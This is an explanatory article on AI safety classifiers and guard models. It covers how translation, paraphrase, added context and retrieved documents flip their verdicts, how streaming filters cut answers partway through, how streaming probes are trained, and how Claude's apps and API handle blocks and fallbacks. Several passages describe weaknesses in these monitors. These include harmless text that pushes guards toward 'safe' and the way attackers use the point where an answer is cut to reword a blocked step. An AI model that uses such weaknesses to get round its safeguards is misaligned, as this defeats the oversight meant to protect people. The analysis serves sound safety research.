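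Some cases were much more extreme than these averages. When a request for the best-rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, the purpose-built TS-Guard went from blocking 12 percent of the steps to 92 percent. Nemotron blocked 36 percent of the steps that followed "Please show me my unread emails" in English, and 93 percent in Amharic. Problems were frequent with long instructions that listed several tasks.

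Translating the request hardly changed the strongest models' verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate was at most 1.1 points above its placebo rate in the three languages it was tested on, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in all five languages. But Gemini also gave identical verdicts when the researchers removed the request. It evidently based its verdicts on the agent's earlier work and the proposed call, so its consistency across languages doesn't show that it interprets Turkish or Amharic requests equally well.

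Part of the translation effect may come from the design of the test. In about 60 percent of the steps, the agent's earlier work restates the request in English, so the guard's input contains a Turkish request and English notes on the same task. Several guards changed their verdicts more often on those steps. A real agent serving a Turkish speaker might write its notes in Turkish, which would remove the mismatch. But the mismatch can't explain the whole effect, because the guards that blocked too much, such as Nemotron, mostly changed their verdicts more often on steps where nothing restated the request.

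### Why the two results differ

Much of the gap between a flip rate of 83 percent and an excess of 1.4 points comes from how flips were counted. Pinneri and Louizos counted a response as flipped if any paraphrase changed its verdict, so their rate grows with the number of paraphrases, just as the share of unstable prompts grows with repeated tries. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared one rewording at a time with the original and subtracted the noise.

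The highest rates also apply only to texts that are ambiguous or scored as unsafe. Suppose 95 percent of texts are clearly safe and their verdicts flip 0.5 percent of the time, while verdicts on the other 5 percent flip half the time. The overall flip rate is then about 3 percent, similar to many of the raw figures for agent guards.

The tasks also differ. *Guarding the Meaning* rewords the text that the guard judges, and much of that text concerns social groups, where tone can be part of the harm. In the agent test, the guard judges a tool call that stays the same when the request changes, so a guard that gives little weight to the request will look very stable.

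*Guarding the Meaning* is closer to the setting in which chat messages are blocked, but the agent test has much better controls. Neither covers the classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI run around their products. Together, they suggest that rewording rarely changes the verdict on a plainly harmless message but often changes it for a message near the threshold. Blocked messages are more likely than most to be near the threshold.

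If a guard model works from written rules, the company's wording of those rules can also change the verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small commercial models the same records of agents' behaviour under differently worded policies. Three people had to agree that the main rewrites preserved the meaning. These rewrites changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, on top of the changes seen in identical reruns. For three of the four models, moving the exceptions to the front changed the most verdicts. Between 18 and 43 percent of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts under these rewrites than in identical reruns.

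### Text the user never typed

Software can add text to a user's message before sending it to the model. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Claude Code combines the message with a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any open files, and sends everything as one request.

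Even a trivial first message in a Claude Code session can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Model configuration* warns that a project folder containing security or biology material can set off the classifier by itself, because the first request includes the project's instruction file and a summary of recent file changes. Developers can check for this by starting Claude Code in a safe mode that leaves out the instruction file and other customisations. The test isn't conclusive, because safe mode still sends folder names and the summary of changes.

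Something similar may have happened to Mike Famulare, whose message "hello!" triggered a switch to another model. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, attributes this to the names of connected tools and the vocabulary of the system prompt, but that is a guess.

A detector that does well on ordinary prose can also make mistakes on text that software produces. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in the material it reads. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but it flagged 30.1 percent of harmless output from an agent's tools in one collection and 66.9 percent in another. Other detectors flagged almost none, so the problem comes from how a detector was trained and isn't inherent in tool output.

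Sometimes the surrounding text really is suspicious, but the agent has already handled it properly. *StepGuard* (2026) reviews its agent guard's 307 false positives by hand and finds 79 of this kind, about a quarter. Another 134 were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

### Harmless documents can push a score down

Extra text doesn't always make a block more likely. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval, in which software looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the request. Five guard models judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. On average, 10.9 percent of the verdicts on the questions changed, ranging from 3 to 24 percent. When the same guards judged answers, 8.4 percent of the verdicts changed.

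The researchers did not subtract the rate at which verdicts change by chance, but chance can't explain all the changes. It would turn about as many right verdicts wrong as wrong verdicts right, whereas 72 percent of the changes on harmful questions went from right to wrong.

About 14 percent of verdicts changed on 1,569 safe questions that resemble harmful ones, and roughly two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Encyclopedia text seems to make these guards more likely to answer "safe", whatever the question. A user with a harmless question might therefore avoid a wrongful block because the search happened to return an encyclopedia article. For answers to safe questions, however, 31 of the 50 changes that the researchers checked by hand were for the worse.

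Adding a single document was enough to cause most of the effect, and even passages picked at random changed many verdicts. More reasoning reduced the flip rate of gpt-oss-120b by only 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions were errors.

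### The same tasks in two harnesses

The most direct evidence about Claude's classifiers comes from LatchBio, a company that has built an AI agent for analyzing biological data. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, LatchBio published results from 10,552 runs on a biology benchmark it wrote itself. The company has a commercial interest in models that answer biology questions.

Some of the tests used two harnesses, which are software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions and tools and running its commands. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8 percent in Claude Code. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original benchmark, which has 146 problems drawn from practical work on where genes are active in a tissue. If the verified version is about the same size, a gap of more than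 32 points is much too large to be chance.

Pi led to more refusals than Claude Code on every benchmark that LatchBio ran in both harnesses. With Opus 5, however, Claude Code led to more refusals on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Developers therefore can't avoid blocks just by picking the harness that produced fewer refusals with another model. LatchBio makes neither harness, so it has no obvious commercial reason to favour one of them.

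LatchBio does not explain the gap. The two harnesses put different instructions and tool descriptions around the same task, which could change the score directly. They may also lead the model to take different steps, such as opening other files or printing more of their contents. This second explanation is plausible because *SpatialBench*, an earlier LatchBio post, found that the choice of harness affected Opus 4.5's results as much as a change of model did.

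On the biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost at once, presumably because the input classifier reacted to the task itself. On the other tests, most came after the model had started its analysis, which suggests that material it came across during the work triggered them. In a typical case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands.

The model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for gene activity data, before 40 percent of these later refusals. LatchBio suspects that the raw data contributed to the blocks. But opening such a file is an ordinary step in this kind of analysis, and LatchBio doesn't report how often the model opened one in runs that finished. If it did so just as often, the data files would be a poor explanation for the blocks.

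## Why does an answer stop partway through?

An answer stops partway through when the software shows text to the user before the classifier has finished judging it. If the score crosses the threshold while the model is still writing, the software can only withhold the rest or remove the text already on the screen. This is why the answer to the pharmacology student's question about captopril broke off after two sentences.

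A company could prevent these cuts by checking each answer in full before showing any of it, but users would have to wait. Companies choose among three ways of delivering a checked answer, each with a different balance between waiting time and the risk of showing harmful text.

### Three ways to deliver a checked answer

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second. If the software holds a 1,000-token answer until it is complete and checked, the user waits 20 seconds plus the time for the check, but a blocked answer never reaches the screen. F5, a security software company, documents a product that works this way. Even if a customer's program asks for a stream, the product collects the whole answer first and returns it in one piece.

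The software can also release the answer in checked pieces. It gathers some text, runs the filter on it, and either releases it and moves on to the next piece or ends the answer with an error. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes this as the default for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the same default, which its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls synchronous mode.

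Agents built on Amazon's service use pieces of 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, and the model in the example would write that much in about a quarter of a second. Larger pieces need fewer checks, but the text then arrives in bursts. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, covers complaints that answers from Azure arrive slowly and in big chunks. Some users solved the problem by switching to Microsoft's asynchronous filter mode.

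The asynchronous filter sends each token to the user without delay and checks the text in the background. Microsoft guarantees only that a warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 170 words, or five seconds of writing in the example. Microsoft leaves it to the developer's app to remove what the user has already seen. Amazon's similar mode can't mask sensitive information such as names, presumably because they appear on the screen before the scan finds them.

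| Delivery | Wait before the first text appears | Flagged text a user may see | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold until complete | 20 seconds, plus the check | None | F5 |
| Release in checked pieces of 50 characters | About 0.25 seconds, plus the check | None from the piece that fails | AWS, default for agents |
| Release at once, cut later | None | Up to about 1,000 characters | Microsoft, asynchronous filter |

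The times in the table come from the invented example. Microsoft recommends its default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal tools and creative writing. At first, only customers approved to modify their filters could use the asynchronous filter, but now any customer can turn it on.

Checking an answer in pieces can still let harmful content through, because each piece may look harmless when the filter approves it and the harm may become clear only once several pieces are together. The software can then stop the answer, but it has already sent the earlier pieces.

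Microsoft's guide includes a recording of an answer stopping partway through. A user asks an older OpenAI model for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model starts to reproduce them. The filters for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence flag nothing, but a copyright filter detects protected text, which ends the stream. The warning covers characters 65 to 1,056, so almost 1,000 characters had already streamed.

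Some chatbots erase the answer instead of cutting it short. Journalists saw this in January 2025 when they tested the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its blocks enforced political censorship, not rules about weapons or hacking, but they show what a user sees when a check runs after the answer has started to appear. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) reports that the app named the photograph and its date and got as far as "during the Tiananmen…" before a notice appeared that read "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Fortune (2025) reported that whole paragraphs about the Uyghur minority appeared and then vanished.

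Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* describes an answer that appeared in full before a notice replaced it, so anyone reading along could already have seen it. When the testers sent the same prompt in a new chat window, they got a complete answer with no notice.

A company can also combine these designs. OpenAI, for example, pauses suspicious answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra for a further check. This delays only those answers and limits how much more of their text reaches the user.

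### Scoring an answer that isn't finished

Any design that shows text early depends on a classifier that can judge an unfinished answer, which is harder than judging a complete one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

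Streaming therefore adds two kinds of error to the usual ones. A guard can stop an answer because of its opening when the rest would have been safe, or stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen the unsafe part. Making the guard wait for more evidence reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

The training labels make the classifier more likely to flag an answer too early. Cunningham and colleagues label each training exchange as a whole, but the deployed classifier has to score an answer while it is still being written. The simplest solution is to copy the exchange's label to every token, which teaches the classifier to predict "harmful" from the first word of any harmful exchange.

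Take two answers with the same harmless opening. One goes on to explain how to make a poison and has the label 1, while the other goes on to explain how doctors treat poisoning and has the label 0. The classifier has to give the opening the same probability of harm, p, in both cases, because the text is identical. The usual training penalty is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The average penalty for the opening is then:

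−½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p)

If half the training answers that share a harmless opening later turn harmful, the loss for that opening is smallest at p = 0.5, so training pushes its score to 50 percent. If three in ten turned harmful, training would push the score to 30 percent. These scores are reasonable forecasts of how an answer will end. But the opening itself is harmless, and a single score above the threshold ends a streamed answer.

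Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the penalty at each position. The weight depends on the probe's own logit z at that position, after smoothing:

wₜ = e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The full formula also divides each logit by a constant, which the researchers set to 1. Positions with high logits get large weights, and positions the probe scores as harmless get almost none. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with very little penalty, as long as it scores a later position highly.

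For example, if the probe gives the four positions in an answer logits of −3, −3, −3 and +3, the last position gets 99.3 percent of the weight and the others get about 0.25 percent each.

| Label of the whole answer | Penalty if all positions count equally | Penalty with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (the probe is right to fire at the end) | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Harmless (the probe fires by mistake at the end) | 0.80 | 3.03 |

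With equal weights, training would penalise the probe far more for its correct behaviour on the harmful answer than for its false alarm on the harmless one. The weighted loss instead penalises the false alarm more heavily, which makes sense because a single false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

The researchers considered giving weight to every confident score, high or low, but explain that this would fail. The probe would give the opening a confident harmless score, and that correct score would incur a large penalty whenever the answer later turned harmful.

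On Anthropic's stored attacks, the probe missed the fewest when the researchers trained it with both the weights and the smoothing, and the most when they used neither. All versions refused the same share of ordinary conversations, so the better ones didn't catch more attacks just by refusing more often overall. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even at the last token, which they acknowledge may make the attacks look less successful than they were. The test supports the weighted loss as a way to catch more attacks, but it doesn't measure how early the probe stopped answers or how many harmless openings it cut off.

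### How smoothing delays the cut

The running average that smooths the probe's scores also affects when a cut happens. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that at each token the average keeps 90 percent of its old value and takes 10 percent from the new logit:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new logit

If an answer starts harmlessly, with a running average of −2, and then turns harmful, with a logit of +2 for every token, the average after t harmful tokens is 2 − 4 × 0.9ᵗ. It passes 0 at the 7th harmful token and 1 at the 14th. With a blocking threshold of 1, about ten harmful words appear before the answer stops.

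The averaging that causes this delay also protects against a single odd token. The table shows how the delay and the protection change if the average keeps more or less of its old value. The last column assumes one token with a logit of +6 in a harmless passage that averages −2.

| Share of the old average kept | Harmful token at which it passes 0 | Harmful token at which it passes 1 | Average after one odd token of +6 |
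|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2nd | 3rd | 2.0 |
| 90% | 7th | 14th | −1.2 |
| 95% | 14th | 28th | −1.6 |

At 50 percent, the system would stop a harmful answer almost immediately, but it would also stop a harmless one over a single odd token. At 95 percent, it would release about 20 harmful words before the average passed 1.

An answer whose opening scores as very harmless gets a little further before the classifier stops it. If the harmless part had an average of −5 instead of −2, a 90 percent average would pass 0 only at the 12th harmful token. Scoring tokens in batches can delay the cutoff further, and so can a second classifier that has to confirm the alarm while the text keeps streaming.

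The Streaming Content Monitor, built by Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) in *From Judgment to Interference*, uses a different rule. It counts the tokens it scores as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches a preset number. Raising this number from 1 to 10 increased the share of flagged answers that were really harmful from about 84 to 98 percent, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99 to 91 percent. The researchers suggest a low number for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

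A rule that needs many suspicious tokens can never stop a very short harmful answer. HaloGuard 2.0, an open guard model from Astroware AI, stops an answer if one token has a harm probability of at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row reach at least 0.70. The first condition can stop an answer that begins "Sure. Step 1:", and the second catches an answer that becomes harmful more gradually. Lenin and colleagues note that rules based on long runs or averages do well on benchmarks because few of the harmful answers there are short.

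### Training a guard on unfinished answers

Li, Sheng and colleagues tested how classifiers trained on complete answers judge unfinished ones. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on complete answers, then ran each classifier on test answers in two ways, either once at the end or after every new token. They also trained versions of their own Streaming Content Monitor on the same three models to judge unfinished text. The table gives the share of harmless answers that each classifier wrongly flagged.

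| Size of the model | Trained on complete answers, judged at the end | Trained on complete answers, judged at every token | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The largest classifier wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless answers when it judged them as they were being generated, partly because every new token is another chance for a mistake. But the monitor also scores every token, and it flagged either fewer harmless answers than the classifiers that judged only finished answers, or slightly more. A company that uses an ordinary moderation model on a live stream is therefore likely to cut off many answers too early, and most of these cuts are avoidable.

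To train the monitor, the team needed a label for each word. They collected about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers and had a language model label each sentence. In every harmful sentence, they marked the words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful and left words like "of" and "the" unmarked. About a third of the words in the harmful answers were marked. The method is crude, because a word like "water" can be marked as harmful in one sentence and not in the next, but the team had tried two more sophisticated methods and found them less reliable.

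The monitor also learns to predict the label of the whole answer. Training adds another penalty if it rates the answer as harmful but none of the answer's tokens as harmful. On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18 percent of their tokens. The harmful answers in the collection average about 416 words, so a user would typically see around 75 words before the answer stopped.

#### Learning without word-by-word labels

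Labeling individual words takes effort, so several teams have looked for ways to do without such labels. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard from Alibaba that reads the protected model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, and keeps a compact memory of how the risk has developed.

*Kelp* trains its guard on labels for whole answers, with the assumption that harm starts late and doesn't go away. Training treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the answer's label. For the tokens in between, it penalises the guard for changing its score often, and especially for lowering it.

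This training mattered most when any single token could trigger a block. The researchers measured performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a guard catches most harmful answers and raises few false alarms. On prompts from the WildGuard collection, a version with the memory but ordinary training reached 0.84 when only its last score counted, but 0.51 when any token could trigger a block. With the special training, the figures were 0.85 and 0.83. A guard that judges finished answers well can therefore do much worse when it checks an answer token by token.

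*Kelp* also tested its guard under realistic conditions, whereas earlier tests mostly used stored answers from other models. It had ten open models write their own answers and collected 268,000 labelled pairs. The guard added about 0.4 milliseconds per token, which a user wouldn't notice.

The assumption behind the training has drawbacks. *Kelp* learns to treat the first ten tokens of a harmful answer as harmless, even when the answer is harmful from the first word. It also learns not to lower its score, so the score may stay too high when an answer opens alarmingly but turns into a warning. Reflection AI's probe can lower its score again once the model declines a request.

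#### Judging the question instead of the answer

A streaming guard can also do well in tests by relying mostly on the prompt rather than the answer. In the dataset used for the Streaming Content Monitor, almost 99 percent of the harmful answers follow harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would therefore catch nearly all the harmful answers at the first token, but it would also wrongly flag about 37 percent of the harmless ones. The monitor has a low rate of false alarms, so it doesn't rely on this rule alone, but the prompts may partly explain why it stops answers early.

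Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut directly. They wrote 332 pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair responding to the same prompt. One turned harmful partway through, and the other stayed safe. A guard handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful answer and not the safe one.

The first version of the guard was evidently judging the prompt rather than the answers. It got only 13.9 percent of the pairs right. It fired on both answers in 45.8 percent and on neither in 40.4 percent. It never fired on the safe answer alone, which a guard that judged the answers would do at least occasionally. When it fired on a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

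The cause was in the training data. Of about 145,000 unsafe answers, only 2.2 percent contained any safe text before the harmful part. The guard had almost no examples of answers that start safe and become harmful, so it could learn to classify answers from the prompt alone.

The team then generated about 106,000 more answers. They paired each safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, written by the same model so that the guard couldn't tell them apart by style. About half of the unsafe answers began safely, and the team knew where the harm started because they had generated the safe and harmful parts separately. The pairing was important because, when the team had earlier relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts, the guard started to treat whole topics as safe. The rate of false alarms halved, but the share of harmful answers caught fell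 by 17 percentage points.

The released guard averages the weights of the first version and a version trained further on the new answers. On six standard tests, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912, out of 12,347 answers. But the averaging undid part of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of training, the version trained on the new answers detected the turn in 72.6 percent of answers that became harmful partway through, while an equal average of the two versions detected it in 47.6 percent. The average still did better on the standard tests, which mostly check whether a guard reaches the right verdict, not when it does. A company that compares guards by such scores could therefore choose one that cuts answers off later.

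#### Predicting how the answer will continue

A streaming guard may block an answer at the word "overdose" in the phrase "how to overdose", even if the rest of the answer is about preventing one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and presents a guard that predicts where an ambiguous opening is going, much as a human reader can.

*FreoStream* starts with an ordinary streaming guard, which scores each token. When a token looks unsafe, a second component writes a short prediction of the rest of the answer and reasons about the text as a whole. The system blocks the answer only if the second component also judges it unsafe.

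The researchers compared their system with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the open guard they had started from. With GPT-4o as the protected model, refusals of harmless questions about sensitive subjects fell from 28.4 to 7.2 percent. Successful jailbreaks also fell, from 17.2 to 12.5 percent, because the team had separately improved the first guard. Without the prediction step, wrongful refusals rose again to 28.7 percent, while successful jailbreaks hardly changed.

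When the protected model was DeepSeek-R1, the improvement was smaller, from 19.4 to 9.4 percent. The questions were also chosen to sound dangerous, so neither figure measures how often such a guard would interrupt ordinary conversations.

The second component reasons while the protected model keeps writing. This spares users a pause, but when the alarm is justified, the answer is cut off later than it would be with the first guard alone. *FreoStream* thus reduces premature stops partly by allowing more late ones.

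None of these guards can retract text that users have already seen. Lenin and colleagues advise companies that can't tolerate any leak on the most dangerous subjects to hold back a short stretch of text before showing it. Holding back 14 tokens can cover the delay in the timing example above. At 50 tokens per second, users would wait about 0.3 seconds longer for the first word.

### What a cut costs and what it reveals

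A partial answer can be worse than no answer. Suppose a nurse asks about the safe dose of a common painkiller. The model gives the correct daily maximum for healthy adults, but the classifier stops the answer when it turns to liver damage, so the nurse doesn't see the lower limit for patients with liver disease. If the cut falls at the end of a sentence, the answer may look complete. How much this matters depends on what the software does with the partial text and whether it tells the user that the answer was cut off.

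Stopping an agent partway through a task also wastes work. In LatchBio's tests, many refusals came after the analysis had begun. Customers may also have to pay for the unfinished answer. Microsoft, for example, charges for the prompt and the text the model generated before the filter stopped it.

Where an answer stops can hint at the cause. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which DeepSeek's chatbot was listing Chinese Nobel laureates. It had named several scientists, but as soon as it began to write "Liu…", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the whole text vanished. This speed suggests a filter that matches particular names, since one based on a running average would probably have let a few more words through.

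With most safety classifiers, the last visible word is a much less reliable sign of what caused the cut. Smoothing delays the cut until some words after the passage that caused it, and with Microsoft's asynchronous filter the gap can reach about 1,000 characters. The cut can also come too early, as it did with the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, which reacted to the prompt before the answer contained anything harmful. A user who rewords only the last sentence before the cut may therefore be changing text that didn't cause it.

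Attackers can also learn from where an answer stops. Someone who sees it break off at the third step of a procedure knows that the first two steps were not blocked, and can ask for the third in different words. If the system held the answer until it was complete, the attacker would learn only that the request had failed.

Erasing the text prevents anyone who wasn't watching from seeing where the answer stopped, but it also removes any harmless and useful content. Users can still notice the block, and Fortune found that many people on social media had reported seeing DeepSeek's answers disappear this way.

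## What happens after a block?

After a block, Claude's apps usually send the request to a less capable model and show the user that model's answer. Through the API, developers receive the block and have to set up any retry themselves. Either way, the message that triggered the block stays in the conversation, so later requests are often blocked too.

### One request in Claude's apps

Suppose a toxicologist is drafting a report on pesticide residues with Fable 5.2. In the tenth message, the toxicologist asks how one of the compounds disrupts nerve signals. The biology classifier flags the question, and the app sends it to Opus 5. According to Anthropic, the model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, so Opus 5 will also answer the eleventh message, even if it is only a request for a table of contents.

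The toxicologist can select Fable 5.2 again at any time. But the tenth message stays in the conversation, so the same classifier may also flag the next request. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps.

The substitute depends on the subject and on the model the user picked.

| Model the user picked | After a biology block | After a cybersecurity block |
|---|---|---|
| Fable models | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
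| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No substitute | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No substitute | Sonnet 5 |

According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, the first flagged request in a biology session moves the session from Fable to Opus 5, which has its own biology classifier and no fallback model. If that classifier flags a request later in the session, the user gets a refusal. Opus 5's biology safeguards are less strict than Fable's, so these refusals should happen less often than the first switch.

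Claude Code also keeps the session's effort level, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Opus 4.8 to high. If a user hasn't changed the setting, a cybersecurity block therefore moves them to Opus 4.8 at medium effort, so they get a weaker model that also reasons less than it does by default.

When a classifier blocks an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, no substitute model answers, presumably because another Claude model might reveal its own reasoning. People can trigger this block by accident. Anthropic lists common causes, such as a form with a field named "reasoning" or an instruction to fill in a scratchpad before answering. It recommends asking for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, and says questions like "why did you do that?" don't trigger the block.

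Users can turn off automatic switching. A block that would have switched models then pauses the conversation instead, and the user can edit the message or send it unchanged to the weaker model.

### The same request through the API

If the toxicologist's institute has built its own program on the API, the switch happens only if the program's developer has arranged it. The program receives a successful response marked as a refusal, with no text. The developer can have Anthropic's servers retry the request, install an add-on for Anthropic's programming library that retries it, or write the retry code by hand.

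The server-side version needs one extra setting in each request. Developers can list up to three models, which the API tries in order. Since July 2026 they can also write "default" to let Anthropic choose a model for each kind of block (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The server-side version isn't available for the small Haiku 5.5, so its users need one of the other two methods.

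Only a classifier's block triggers this fallback. A refusal that Fable 5.2 writes itself does not, and neither does an overloaded server.

The fallback can also fail when many requests need it at once. Anthropic limits how much each customer can send to each model. If the institute has used up its allowance for Opus 5, the API skips the retry and returns the original block, along with the name of a model to try later. Blocked attempts also count against the first model's allowance.

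### What becomes of a partial answer

When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the fate of the existing text depends on how the developer requested it.

| Setup | Text written before the block | What the fallback model works from |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed, with server-side fallback | Stays, and the new model continues it | The request and the text so far |
| Not streamed, with server-side fallback | The API leaves it out | The request alone |
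| No fallback | The developer should discard it | No second model runs |

A streamed answer can therefore contain text from two models. Fable 5.2 might generate the first three paragraphs and Opus 5 the rest, with a marker in the data between them. The stream includes the model's name at the start, before any block occurs, so a program that records only this name will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.2.

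The second model has to continue the answer from the visible text, without the first model's reasoning or any half-finished tool call. Nobody has published a comparison of these joined answers with answers that a single model wrote.

Without streaming, the fallback model starts the answer from the beginning, so the user doesn't see a switch between models partway through. The customer still pays for the text that the API left out of the response.

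Anthropic tells developers without a fallback to treat a partial answer as incomplete and discard it. Developers who write their own retry can sometimes keep it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a field in the refusal that shows whether another model may continue from the partial answer. If so, the new model also keeps the results of finished web searches and other tools that ran on Anthropic's servers, so they don't have to run again.

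### Why one block leads to more

A language model has no memory between requests, so the software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, and the classifiers check all of it. When the toxicologist asks for a table of contents, the request still contains the question about nerve signals, and the classifier may block the request because of that question. This is why Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the flagged message before continuing.

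An early false positive therefore does more harm than a late one. If the classifier wrongly flags the second message in a 40-message conversation, the user may lose the stronger model for the other 38, whereas a block on the last message affects only one answer.

The API adds a second cause, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the fallback model, but only if they have fallback turned on. Anthropic says it does this so that customers don't keep paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably block.

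Remembered routing is hard to notice. It may send a harmless follow-up question to the weaker model even though Fable 5.2's classifier would have let the question through. Because Fable 5.2 does not run, there is no block to report, and the response has no marker for a switch. The developer can detect the switch only from the model's name and the usage record.

To record which model answered, the API stores the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation's earlier text, rather than the messages themselves. Changing the text changes the hash, so editing the flagged message should also give Fable 5.2 another try, although Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly. It does say that the routing is unreliable, so developers must expect the original model to run again at any time.

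When a model is overloaded, Claude Code switches to a backup for the current turn only and tries the original model again with the next message. After a classifier's block, the session stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back.

### Agents and batches

An agent sends many requests for one task and may hand parts of the work to subagents, which send their own requests. Anthropic advises developers to limit retries per request rather than per turn, because a single turn can produce several blocks, which would quickly use up a per-turn limit.

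Each subagent needs its own fallback, because the setting on the main agent's request does not carry over to model calls made by a tool. If a literature-search subagent has no fallback and is blocked, it may return nothing, and the main agent has to finish the report without the search results. Retry buttons and background jobs can also lack a fallback, because they often build their requests separately.

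When a fallback works, it can leave a team of agents on different models. Bricken and colleagues explained in June 2026 that only the blocked agent moves to the weaker model. The final report may then combine sections by Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and readers would need the usage records to tell which model wrote each section.

In Claude Code, the user's setting for switching in the main conversation also affects subagents. Subagents can't show prompts, so if the user has asked to be prompted before each switch, a subagent that needs to switch fails with an error. The main agent receives the error and decides how to handle the unfinished work. Subagents can switch only if the user allows automatic switching in the main conversation.

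Anthropic also runs agents on its own servers, in a product called Managed Agents. A block there ends the turn and the session goes idle, much as it would after finished work. The field that gives the reason for stopping may contain the same value as for a normal ending, and the field with details of the refusal is sometimes empty, so developers have to check both.

Message batches, which process many requests together in the background, can hide blocks too, because a blocked item comes back as "succeeded". If a company submits 10,000 summaries overnight and 50 are blocked, its report will show no failures, but 50 summaries will be missing or incomplete. Server-side fallback doesn't work in batches, and adding the setting to an item causes an error, so the company has to search the results for refusals and send those items to another model.

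Because error monitoring misses these blocks, Anthropic suggests that developers count both blocks and answers from a fallback model, and set an alert on the difference. The difference is the number of blocked requests that no other model answered.

Some software turns blocks into errors, which makes them easier to notice. Willison's *llm-anthropic 0.28* (2026) announced a special error for Claude's refusals in his widely used command-line tool. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has a similar option. By default, Inspect usually gives a blocked task a score of zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure".

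### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic charges customers for the tokens a model reads and writes. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the request and the text written up to that point, whatever the subject. If the block comes before any text, the customer pays for blocks about biology, frontier model development and the extraction of reasoning, but not for those about cybersecurity or other harms, or those without a category.

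Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for blocked requests that had produced no text. On September 24, it started charging for them again in those three subjects. The company says it did this because it wants to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale, and because it measures few false positives in these subjects. Attackers may send thousands of versions of one request to find one that passes, and when blocks are free, they pay only for the versions that get through.

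Charging for blocked requests is probably a weak deterrent. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, an attacker would pay $160 for 10,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each. That might deter a student, but it would hardly matter to an organised group.

Legitimate users can pay more for each block because their requests are often longer. Suppose the toxicologist's conversation and files total 100,000 tokens. The table shows what the institute would pay for input before it gets an answer, with no discount for stored text.

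| What happens to the request | Fable 5.2 | Fallback model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 answers | $0.80 | – | $0.80 |
| Cybersecurity block, then Opus 4.8 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Biology block, then Opus 5 | $0.80 | $0.50 | $1.30 |

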